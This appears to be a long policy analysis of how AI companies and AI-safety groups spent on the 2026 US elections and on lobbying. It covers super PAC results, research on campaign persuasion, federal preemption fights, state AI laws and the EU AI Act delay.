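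An advertisement only has to help its candidate win, and most voters don't choose a candidate because of AI policy. In a Republican primary, loyalty to Trump is a much stronger argument than a promise to limit state regulation. An advertisement defending light AI rules could also lose the candidate votes by drawing attention to an unpopular position.

Even when an advertisement talks to voters about Trump and never mentions AI, politicians can find out who paid for it. Candidates usually know who is spending money on them, and their opponents can look up the filings. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry that spends heavily and "may be afraid of making them angry by going against them".

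Safety groups have a less obvious reason to avoid the subject of AI, because most voters support their position. But voters are much less concerned about AI than about the cost of living, so a popular position on AI may win fewer votes than an ordinary campaign message. Safety groups also support candidates in Republican primaries, where opponents could attack those candidates over money from Anthropic.

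The tactic has a drawback for both networks, because a candidate who wins on other issues has made no promise to voters about AI. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then backed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

One way to reduce this risk is to choose candidates who already agree. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the aim was "to elect kindred spirits", not to change anyone's mind. That fits Gober and Steinmann, who had both campaigned on AI-friendly positions. But Leading the Future also spent money on candidates who had little record on AI and were running in safe seats, which looks more like an attempt to buy goodwill.

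Carson argues that the crypto industry's method will not work as well for AI, because AI is "a broad, general-purpose technology that everyone has a view on". Few voters in 2024 had firm opinions about crypto regulation, so Fairshake could usually spend without starting an argument about crypto. More people want to expose the AI industry's role in political spending. The American Prospect reported that Demand Progress, a progressive non-profit, had set up AI Money Watch to track Leading the Future's spending. If opponents can tell voters who paid for an advertisement, AI can become an issue in the race even when the advertisement doesn't mention it.

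## What the 2026 elections showed about AI money

Both networks claimed success after the elections of 3 November. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Leading the Future had backed more than 40 winners. It is hard to tell whether AI money caused any of these results, even in the race where the networks spent the most.

### The New York primary

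Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026 with 39 percent of the vote. Bores, who had sponsored the state's AI law, came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, was a distant third.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Sledge found in campaign finance records that the Leading the Future and Public First networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which leaves about $13 million for Bores. Public First's super PACs reported a similar amount to the FEC, but Public First's own figure is $15 million. The extra $2 million may be advertising by its non-profit or money it passed to another group.

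*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a still higher figure for Bores, $19 million. That total covers pro-safety super PACs in general, so about $4 million of it probably came from groups other than Public First.

We can learn little from Bores's loss about what the spending on either side achieved. Lasher, his main rival, was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to help him, Rogelberg reports. Together with the $8 million of attacks on Bores, that makes about $18 million, which is close to the $13 million to $19 million spent supporting Bores.

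Both sides had also probably spent far past the point where another dollar could do much. About 90,000 people voted in each of the district's recent primaries. If turnout was similar in 2026, the AI groups spent about $300 per vote cast. Neyman had estimated that a small gift to Bores's campaign would bring in one more vote for every $300. That rate can't have held for anything like the whole amount, because $19 million would then have bought Bores 63,000 votes, while Lasher's 39 percent would have been only about 35,000.

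Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue the same regulation of AI as Bores. He told the two AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". The similarity between the candidates reduces the value of the outcome, the second factor in the donor's formula. Suppose a safety donor values having Bores in Congress at 100, Lasher at 70 and a member with no interest in AI at zero. With Lasher as the likely alternative, a Bores win was worth 30 points to the donor, not 100. A donor who wanted to keep Bores out also had less to gain.

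Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg he thought the spending was also partly a warning from Leading the Future to other politicians who might lead a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and it provoked a backlash that also reached other politicians.

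The vote count cannot show whether the warning worked. Finding out would require comparing how many legislators sponsored AI bills before and after June, and accounting for everything else that made AI more prominent that summer.

### The November tallies

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count two days after the election. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won, or 59 percent. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. One was the Senate race in Mississippi, where the incumbent it supported, Cindy Hyde-Smith, lost, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*, in a state that Trump had won by 20 points in 2024. NDTV Profit did not name the other race, so Leading the Future's final total is 41 or 42 out of 48, or about 85 to 88 percent.

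AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Many of those seats were never in doubt. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

Reports that combine AI money with crypto money give a different impression. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that nearly three quarters of the two industries' spending went to competitive races, and that their side lost nine of the twelve called by the next morning. But crypto groups accounted for $170.5 million of the $250 million (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*), including more than $64 million spent in Ohio to try to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. AI groups had spent about $7 million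 across six of the nine defeats, roughly a tenth of the $74.7 million that the two industries spent on the losing side.

The table lists contested races in which AI groups spent money, including spending in the primaries. Most of the figures come from White's count.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
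| Mississippi, Senate | Part of a $2 million campaign in several states, for Hyde-Smith (R) | Scott Colom (D) |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
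| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), and Guardrails Alliance money against him | Flint's Democratic opponent |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel (D) |
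| Florida, 25th district | More than $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz (D) |

The money in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group. Public First spent money to help Marques and Ricketts, and Leading the Future spent money to help Hyde-Smith, Flint, Buckhout and Moskowitz.

Democrats won 11 of these 12 races. AI groups helped ten Republicans, and nine of them lost, regardless of which network had helped them. Every Democrat the groups helped, directly or by attacking an opponent, won. Any effect AI money had in these races was too small to stand out against the swing between the parties.

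The race in California's 34th district is more informative because Representative Jimmy Gomez lost to a fellow Democrat, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, so a swing against Republicans cannot explain the result. Guardrails Alliance had spent heavily against Gomez and another $300,000 supporting Gonzalez-Torres, according to UA.News. However, voters in a year of upsets may have wanted a new representative anyway, and one race isn't enough to separate that from the effect of the advertisements.

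### South Carolina

The largest sum of AI money in a general election went to Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost with 46.5 percent of the vote in a state that Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

NDTV Profit and White put AI spending for Graham at about $4.1 million. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives $4.5 million, and Stan gives $4.8 million, as do Miller and colleagues. The highest figure seems to be the best supported, because subtracting Building the Future's $2.51 million leaves $2.29 million, which fits the "over $2 million" that Daily Caller News Foundation reports for American Mission.

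The lower totals may come from filings with earlier cut-off dates, although Rouhandeh's article appeared five days before White's. Miller and colleagues attribute the entire $4.8 million to Building the Future, but this doesn't match what that committee reported.

Building the Future entered the race in the final weeks, when a seat the Republicans had expected to keep began to look vulnerable. This timing makes the result hard to interpret, because candidates who are already in trouble often lose even if the advertising works. Graham might have lost by more without the money, or the money might have hurt her by reinforcing the nickname.

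Mississippi is a rough comparison. Leading the Future announced only $2 million for Senate races in several states, including Mississippi and South Carolina, so Hyde-Smith received much less AI money than Graham. She also lost a state that Trump had won easily, with a few dozen votes separating the candidates the day after the election. Two states can't establish much, but these results don't suggest that the extra millions protected Graham.

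### Wiener, Rutinel and Foushee

The safety network's best-known winners are two state legislators who wrote major AI laws and a member of Congress who works on the subject. Scott Wiener won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving, after Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Neyman estimated in 2025 that Wiener had a 45 percent chance of winning if Pelosi retired, but one win is not enough to tell whether that estimate was right or how much the $3 million helped.

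Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's AI law, defeated the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans. In the primary, Rutinel also received $977,000 in support from You Can Push Back, a super PAC focused on AI regulation and funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Rutinel made his AI record central to his campaign, so his victory shows that a candidate can campaign openly for AI regulation and win a Republican-held seat. But Democrats won similar seats across the country, many without help from AI groups.

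The strongest case that Public First's money mattered is probably the March primary in North Carolina between Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI, and Nida Allam, a progressive challenger. A Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million supporting Foushee. At Neyman's figure of $300 a vote, that would be about 5,300 votes, which could decide a close primary.

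NDTV Profit calls Foushee's win narrow, while Miller and colleagues wrote that she "sailed" to victory. If it was narrow, the money may well have decided the race. But she was already in Congress, and incumbents usually survive primary challenges.

### Winners who disagree with their backers

A win counts toward a network's total even if the candidate then opposes what the network wants. Leading the Future supported the campaign of Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, but he backed state AI regulation. Public First ran advertisements for him too, because he seemed to oppose federal preemption, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). He had also signalled support for Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI bill of rights. Of the two networks, only Public First agreed with him that states should be free to regulate AI.

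Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, is a less clear case. He was one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, but he called for "federal guardrails to make sure this technology happens carefully and transparently" in a statement to NDTV Profit. The network can accept federal rules if they are light enough, so McAdams may still vote as it hopes.

Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support from the network, is closer to its position. He acknowledged concerns about AI but said federal legislation should preserve American innovation and competitiveness. Neither statement commits the member to a particular bill.

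By late October, groups that favoured the AI industry had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to Rouhandeh. Republicans will lose control of both chambers in January, so the winning Republicans these groups backed won't chair committees or decide which bills get hearings. Those in the Senate can still help to filibuster bills.

### How to win 42 races without changing any

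A political network can easily achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 40 percent chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect about 42 of the 48 to win, which is as good as Leading the Future's record.

If the network's money raised each of the eight weaker candidates' chances of winning by 10 percentage points, the network should expect only 0.8 more wins. Luck changes the total by more than that, so the win rate would look much the same whether or not the money worked. The probabilities are invented, but most of Leading the Future's general-election money did go to safe seats.

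*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which a group gives relatively small sums to near-certain winners to earn their loyalty and improve its own record. The crypto industry used this strategy before AI groups did. In 2024, 82 percent of the candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the crypto exchange Coinbase, had at least a 75 percent chance of winning. White concludes that the crypto and AI groups' undefeated record was in races their candidates were always going to win.

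It can also be hard to tell how much AI money contributed to a primary win. Fox News reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $1.5 million on Republican primaries in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, all in districts that Republicans normally hold. Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates, including Flint in Montana, and his endorsement helps in a Republican primary. Flint won the nomination but lost the general election in a seemingly safe district.

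White's *Election results* assesses crypto and AI spending in the primaries for 88 of the seats on the November ballot. The spenders got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the dollars went to the winning side. Groups seem to have spent more per race where the outcome was in doubt, and they lost more often there. According to CNBC, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries by July, as had 10 of Public First's 11. Public First had spent more on the one who lost, Bores, than on the other 10 combined.

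A national swing can also make a network's spending look more or less effective than it was. UA.News reports that Public First did better with its Democrats than with its Republicans, several of whom lost. If 2026 had been a good year for Republicans, the same spending might have produced nearly the opposite record. The same caution applies to Carson's claim, because Republicans who opposed strict AI rules lost alongside Republicans backed by AI safety groups.

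Comparing each result with a forecast made before the money arrived would remove much of this problem. If a network's candidates were forecast to win 38 races in total and won 42, that would be some evidence that the money helped. But the donors may have known things the forecasters didn't, such as private poll results, so their candidates could beat the forecast even if the advertising did nothing.

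### What research on campaign persuasion predicts

Political scientists have tested campaign persuasion more carefully than is possible with a single election. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a campaign randomly chose which voters to visit, call or mail, and researchers then compared how contacted and uncontacted voters planned to vote. The average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero.

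Most of the exceptions had a specific explanation. Contact long before the election sometimes changed people's preferences, but the change had faded by election day. Campaigns also had some success when they attacked a candidate for an unusually unpopular position and worked hard to find voters who would care. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to decide.

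Most of the 49 experiments tested personal contact and mail, so they provide less evidence about the television advertising that super PACs mainly buy. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw studied television in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), using election results from 2000 to 2018. They found that an advantage in advertising increased a candidate's share of the vote, mainly by changing voters' minds rather than by getting supporters to turn out. The effect was much larger in races for offices such as state treasurer or attorney general than in presidential elections. Voters know much less about candidates for those state offices, so an advertisement can change what they think.

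These findings support Leading the Future's decision to concentrate on primaries. The best opportunity would be a primary with little news coverage, few other advertisers and no well-known candidate. Chris Gober's Republican primary in Texas was closer to this than the Bores race in New York. American Mission spent about $372,000 on its advertisement for Gober, according to The Texas Tribune, and he won the nomination. AI groups spent about 70 times as much on the Bores race, which received national attention and in which voters repeatedly heard from both sides.

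The research gives less support to the late campaign for Graham. Voters usually know a lot about a sitting senator, and the party labels were on the ballot. The exception for unpopular positions may have helped Andrews instead, because she could attack Graham over data centres. Kalla and Broockman found that such attacks also required expensive work to identify the right voters, so an unpopular position alone may not be enough.

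Sides and colleagues measured the effect of advertising more than the opponent, so $5 million of advertising has less effect if the opponent responds with $5 million. When both AI networks spend on the same race, each may need to keep spending to avoid losing ground, even though their combined spending barely changes the result.

### A test that could measure the effect

White told NPR that the AI groups' spending was "a real experiment this time", according to Michigan Public. A scientific experiment would need similar races without the money for comparison, and the donors could not choose which races got it.

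A network could run a randomized test of its spending. Before the primaries, it would list the races it was willing to spend in and pair similar ones, for example two open Republican seats with candidates of similar experience. It would flip a coin for each pair, spend an agreed amount in the chosen race and stay out of the other. A national swing or a general rise in concern about AI would affect both races in a pair, so the average difference in vote share between the supported and unsupported candidates would estimate the effect of the spending.

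Elections are hard to predict, so the test needs many races. Suppose results in House general elections typically differ by 5 percentage points from what would be expected given everything known beforehand. If advertising adds one point, the experiment would need about 390 races with the money and 390 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, but the House has only 435 seats.

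Primaries are harder to predict, but advertising may have more effect there. If results typically differ from expectations by 10 points and the advertising adds four points, the experiment would need about 100 races in each group, which is still more than Leading the Future's 48 candidates.

Randomising within a race is more practical. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues did this with about $2 million of television and radio advertising for Texas governor Rick Perry early in his 2006 re-election campaign (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). They randomly chose when the television advertising started in each media market, the area served by the same local stations, and how much of it ran, and they interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. The advertisements had a strong effect on whom people planned to vote for, but it faded quickly.

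If AI groups' advertisements work the same way, they have more direct effect near election day than several months earlier. Neyman's case for early gifts is still consistent with this, because it rests on endorsements and discouraging rivals. But a network that wants to persuade voters would have less reason to spend early than a donor who wants to establish a new candidate.

Researchers can still learn something without a network's cooperation. Sides and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a media-market border, which are similar places where people see different advertisements. Researchers could make the same comparison in South Carolina, where some northern counties get their television from Charlotte, North Carolina. If AI groups bought much more advertising in one market than in its neighbour, a difference in Graham's vote across the border would be evidence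 that the advertising had an effect. Television stations have to publish records of the political advertising they sell, so the data should exist.

Neither method would capture the effect on politicians who weren't on the ballot. Measuring that requires data on what legislators do, such as the bills they sponsor and the amendments they support. Researchers would also need to know which legislators had reason to think the network might target them next.

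## Passing and blocking AI laws while the technology moves

If political spending changes what legislators do, the change should show up in which AI bills pass, and most do not. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). State legislators introduced 1,134 in 2025 and enacted 131, or about one in nine. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the state count, which comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group.

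### Why blocking is cheaper than passing

A group that defends the current rules has an easier job than one that wants to change them. To give the four-stage federal bill an even chance of becoming law, supporters would have to raise its chance of passing each stage to about 84 percent. An opponent could limit its overall chance to 10 percent by keeping its chance at one stage to 10 percent, even if it were certain to pass the other three.

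The defender doesn't need a draft or a coalition that agrees on the details. The defender also benefits when a Congress ends, because bills that haven't passed expire. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any AI bill now before Congress that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027. These advantages fit the 98-issue study, in which policy stayed the same more often than it changed.

The advantage of defending the status quo shrinks when challengers keep trying. A proposal with a 15 percent chance of passing each year has a 56 percent chance of passing within five years. Once it passes, it becomes the status quo, and its supporters gain the defenders' advantage.

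### Policy drift

Opponents of new AI laws also gain from policy drift, a term the political scientist Jacob Hacker used in a 2004 article on American social policy. A rule drifts when its text stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances have changed. For example, Congress last raised the federal minimum wage in 2009, to $7.25 an hour, and inflation has since cut its purchasing power by about a third. Hacker and Paul Pierson later argued that drift is often deliberate, because groups that gain from an outdated rule work to stop anyone updating it.

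When AI advances quickly, the law can fall far out of date within a year, because developers can release more capable systems under rules written for weaker ones. Anyone who profits from these advances only has to block new restrictions and doesn't need to pass a law.

But each advance also raises the pressure to act, which can change which laws a company supports. Suppose a mild federal law would cost a company 10, a strict one 50, and no law nothing. If the company thinks fighting the mild law has a 10 percent chance of leading to the strict one, fighting has an expected cost of 5, and the company is better off fighting. If a run of incidents raises that chance to 30 percent, the expected cost rises to 15, and the company is better off helping the mild law pass. Leading the Future's call to settle the rules "now and urgently" fits this calculation, though a company might also want to sound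 responsible.

A safety group that expects more incidents has the opposite reason to wait, especially if the mild law would override stronger state laws.

Drift can also work against the industry. Several AI laws and bills apply only to developers above a certain size, measured by revenue or by the computing power used in training. As companies grow and training runs get larger, an unchanged rule can cover ten developers where it once covered three.

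### What companies and safety groups spend on lobbying

Federal filings give the best figures for direct lobbying, although they omit lobbying of state governments. Meta, long the largest spender, put $26.29 million into federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. These companies also lobby on other issues, including trade, privacy and digital taxes, so only part of this money went to lobbying on AI.

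Companies that work mainly on AI spend less, but their spending is growing much faster. The second-quarter figures below come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Meta's third-quarter total comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the other three third-quarter totals come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

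| Company | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | $5.9 million | About flat |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $2.15 million | +72% |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million | +7% |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million | +28% |

Meta had spent $5.8 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), so its budget barely changed over a year of AI incidents and record public concern. But Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its first-half total nearly tripled from a year earlier to $3.53 million, and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial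 Times.

POGO puts third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, up 61 percent in a year. The amounts in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why the same three reports would add up to more. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, some of which the companies may already have counted.

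The trade associations TechNet and NetChoice also spent $440,000 and $60,000, respectively, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26 percent of the total, worked on AI in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2020. Many of these lobbyists represent hospitals, banks and other clients with an interest in AI, and AI may be a small part of their work.

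Lobbying records for safety groups are much thinner. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), or ARI, a non-profit whose president is Brad Carson of Public First, reported $230,000 for the third quarter of 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts the fund's lobbying at about $420,000 for 2025, about a fifth of what Anthropic spent in one quarter of 2026, but the wiki's checker could not verify the figure. The same site lists $2.1 million for ARI without saying which years it covers. According to Legis1, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is connected to a large funder of AI safety work, filed two reports of $110,000 each for the second quarter of 2026, but neither gives a subject.

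Companies spend far more than safety groups on direct lobbying. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Public First's budget and Anthropic's support for some safety rules are counterexamples.

Anthropic's lobbying is also hard to place on either side. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists seven lobbyists and more than a dozen bills, including the chip-export bills that Congress took up again in November. Federal law doesn't require a company to disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill, and the form leaves that out. Anthropic lobbied on "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which may or may not include the most important federal safety proposal of that quarter.

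### The fight over state laws

Technology companies usually defend the absence of federal AI rules, but to override state rules they need Congress to pass a preemption law. States and safety groups only have to block it.

A federal law preempting state AI laws would spare the industry from fighting bills in every state. If opposing or amending a state bill cost $10,000 on average, contesting all 1,134 of the 2025 bills would cost $11.3 million, and legislators would introduce new ones the following year. The $10,000 figure is invented and probably too low for a serious fight. CCIA also argues that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Its chief economist attributes $561 billion of that to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

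Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among those pushing for a ban on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so the moratorium would not have faced a filibuster.

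The Senate still voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. ARI had helped to organise a letter against it from 260 state lawmakers in all 50 states, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats, according to Longterm Wiki.

The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. A compromise had collapsed shortly before the vote, and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, joined the majority once the provision had no chance. The vote was still a clear defeat for the better-funded side. The letter cost very little, and its signers had their own reason to protect their power to legislate.

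House Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time looking for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders left it out in early December. Both attempts used a large bill that Congress was likely to pass. A provision in such a bill needs fewer separate votes, but it is also easy to drop because few legislators will risk the whole bill to keep it.

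Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, and on 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A month later, Axios' *AI+ Government* said the goal of overriding state AI laws was distant, partly because Republicans would struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into a bill that Democrats could support.

### The bill that changed sides

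The most serious attempt at such a bill came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who released a 269-page draft on 4 June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them.

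In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, while still letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

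Carson called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI had already started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against a ban on state AI laws. Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed overriding state laws.

The June text was a discussion draft, although Crowell & Moring dates the bill's introduction to that month. Obernolte and Trahan formally introduced a version on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

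On 19 November, about two weeks after the Democrats won both chambers, Trahan announced that she would turn this clause into a federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

Safety groups got most of what they had asked for on preemption, but the election explains the timing better than the advertisements do. Trahan kept the clause in the July bill, after the advertising campaign had started, and dropped it only when the election strengthened her party's position. The advertisements may still have made the clause more uncomfortable for her.

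The floor also makes the bill harder to pass. Even with 56 Senate seats, Democrats will need Republican votes and Trump's signature, and Republicans who accepted safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws now get less in return. In the House, some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI that would take subjects away from them, according to Semafor reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. If several committees claim the bill, it could be stopped in any of them.

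### What the states passed

Industry groups lost several fights in state capitals but often got a weaker law, most clearly in California. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state enacted SB 53, a narrower law without the first bill's liability for catastrophic harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it.

In New York, Bores's bill passed the legislature in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes, which cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Under the federal draft of June 2026, a developer could have accrued $1 million in fines, New York's reduced maximum for a first violation, in a single day.

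CCIA had less success in Connecticut. It opposed SB 5, a broad AI law, at a committee hearing in March 2026 and wrote to Governor Ned Lamont in May asking him to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed the bill. This is weak evidence about the effect of spending, since testimony and letters are among the cheapest forms of lobbying.

An AI law can change a lot after the governor signs it, as Colorado's did. In May 2024 the state passed a law requiring companies that use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and businesses spent the following year asking for changes. In August 2025 legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, and in 2026 they replaced it with a weaker law before the original took effect.

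Spending on these fights is scattered across state records, where a company's report may cover many bills, and federal totals exclude it entirely. Adding up lobbying in all 50 states could therefore change the comparison between companies and safety groups, though nothing suggests that the result would favour the safety groups.

More of these fights are likely in the states. Democrats gained six governorships in November and full control of six more state governments. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia plans to bring back a bill he withdrew earlier in 2026 that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

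### Europe's delay

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and rules for AI built into regulated products were due to apply a year later. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November.

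The delay became law in July 2026, days before the first deadline. The companies had asked for 24 months. They got 16 months for rules on uses such as hiring, which now start on 2 December 2027, and 12 months for rules on regulated products, which now start on 2 August 2028.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, estimated that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on EU lobbying in 2025, up from €113 million two years earlier. Those figures cover all digital issues, not just AI. Lobbying was also only one cause of the delay. The bodies writing the technical standards that companies would use to comply had fallen behind, which gave regulators some reason to postpone the duties until it was clear how to meet them.

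The delay leaves in place some rules that safety groups care about. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and agents, had been subject to separate duties since August 2025. A later deadline for hiring software therefore matters less to someone worried about catastrophic risk than news of the delay might suggest.

### Delaying, diluting and passing

The table compares these fights to help show what industry lobbying achieved. The companies did not always agree, so the middle column gives the position of the main industry groups that took one.

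| Fight | What industry groups sought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and spending bill, July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws | The Senate removed it |
| Defence bill, December 2025 | Preemption of state AI laws | House leaders left it out |
| California, 2024 to 2025 | No frontier safety law | A veto, then a narrower law |
| New York, 2025 | No law, or a weaker one | A weaker law |
| Connecticut, 2026 | A veto | The governor signed the law |
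| Colorado, 2024 to 2026 | Changes or delay | A delay, then a weaker law |
| European Union, 2025 to 2026 | A two-year pause | Delays of 16 and 12 months |

Industry groups won something in four of the five fights where they wanted to stop, soften or postpone rules, and nothing in the two where they wanted Congress to pass preemption. Seven prominent fights are a small sample, and people are more likely to remember laws that passed than bills that died. The roughly 1,000 state AI bills from 2025 that didn't become law that year might include many industry victories, but they probably also include many bills that would have failed without any lobbying.

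The advantage of defending existing rules explains a good part of the industry's success in the states and of the success that defenders of state laws had in Congress. Those defenders twice beat better-funded opponents when they only had to keep a provision out, so money doesn't explain both patterns.

Colorado and the EU fit this pattern even though the industry changed existing laws there, because the duties had not yet begun. No company had paid for compliance, no regulator had built a staff around enforcement, and no voter had lost a familiar protection. Until a duty starts, nobody has to do anything, so postponing it is much like blocking a new rule. When a duty starts a year or two after a law passes, opponents have that long to try to postpone it.

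A group can also block a bill by adding a provision that the bill's supporters cannot accept. Issue One says Meta tried this with the Kids Online Safety Act by seeking to give companies immunity from lawsuits over child safety and privacy, though Meta might just as well have wanted the immunity itself. Adding one such amendment costs far less than persuading a majority to vote against the bill.

The Senate's 73 to 25 vote on 9 November to advance a permitting bill is some evidence that Congress can still pass rules the public cares about. Among other things, the bill would protect households from electricity costs caused by data centres. Infobae reports that Anthropic lobbied on a bill to make data-centre companies pay such costs, but does not say which side it took. Frontier safety legislation has not yet had a comparable vote, though the issue affects far fewer people's monthly bills.

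### Do three-year terms make sense?

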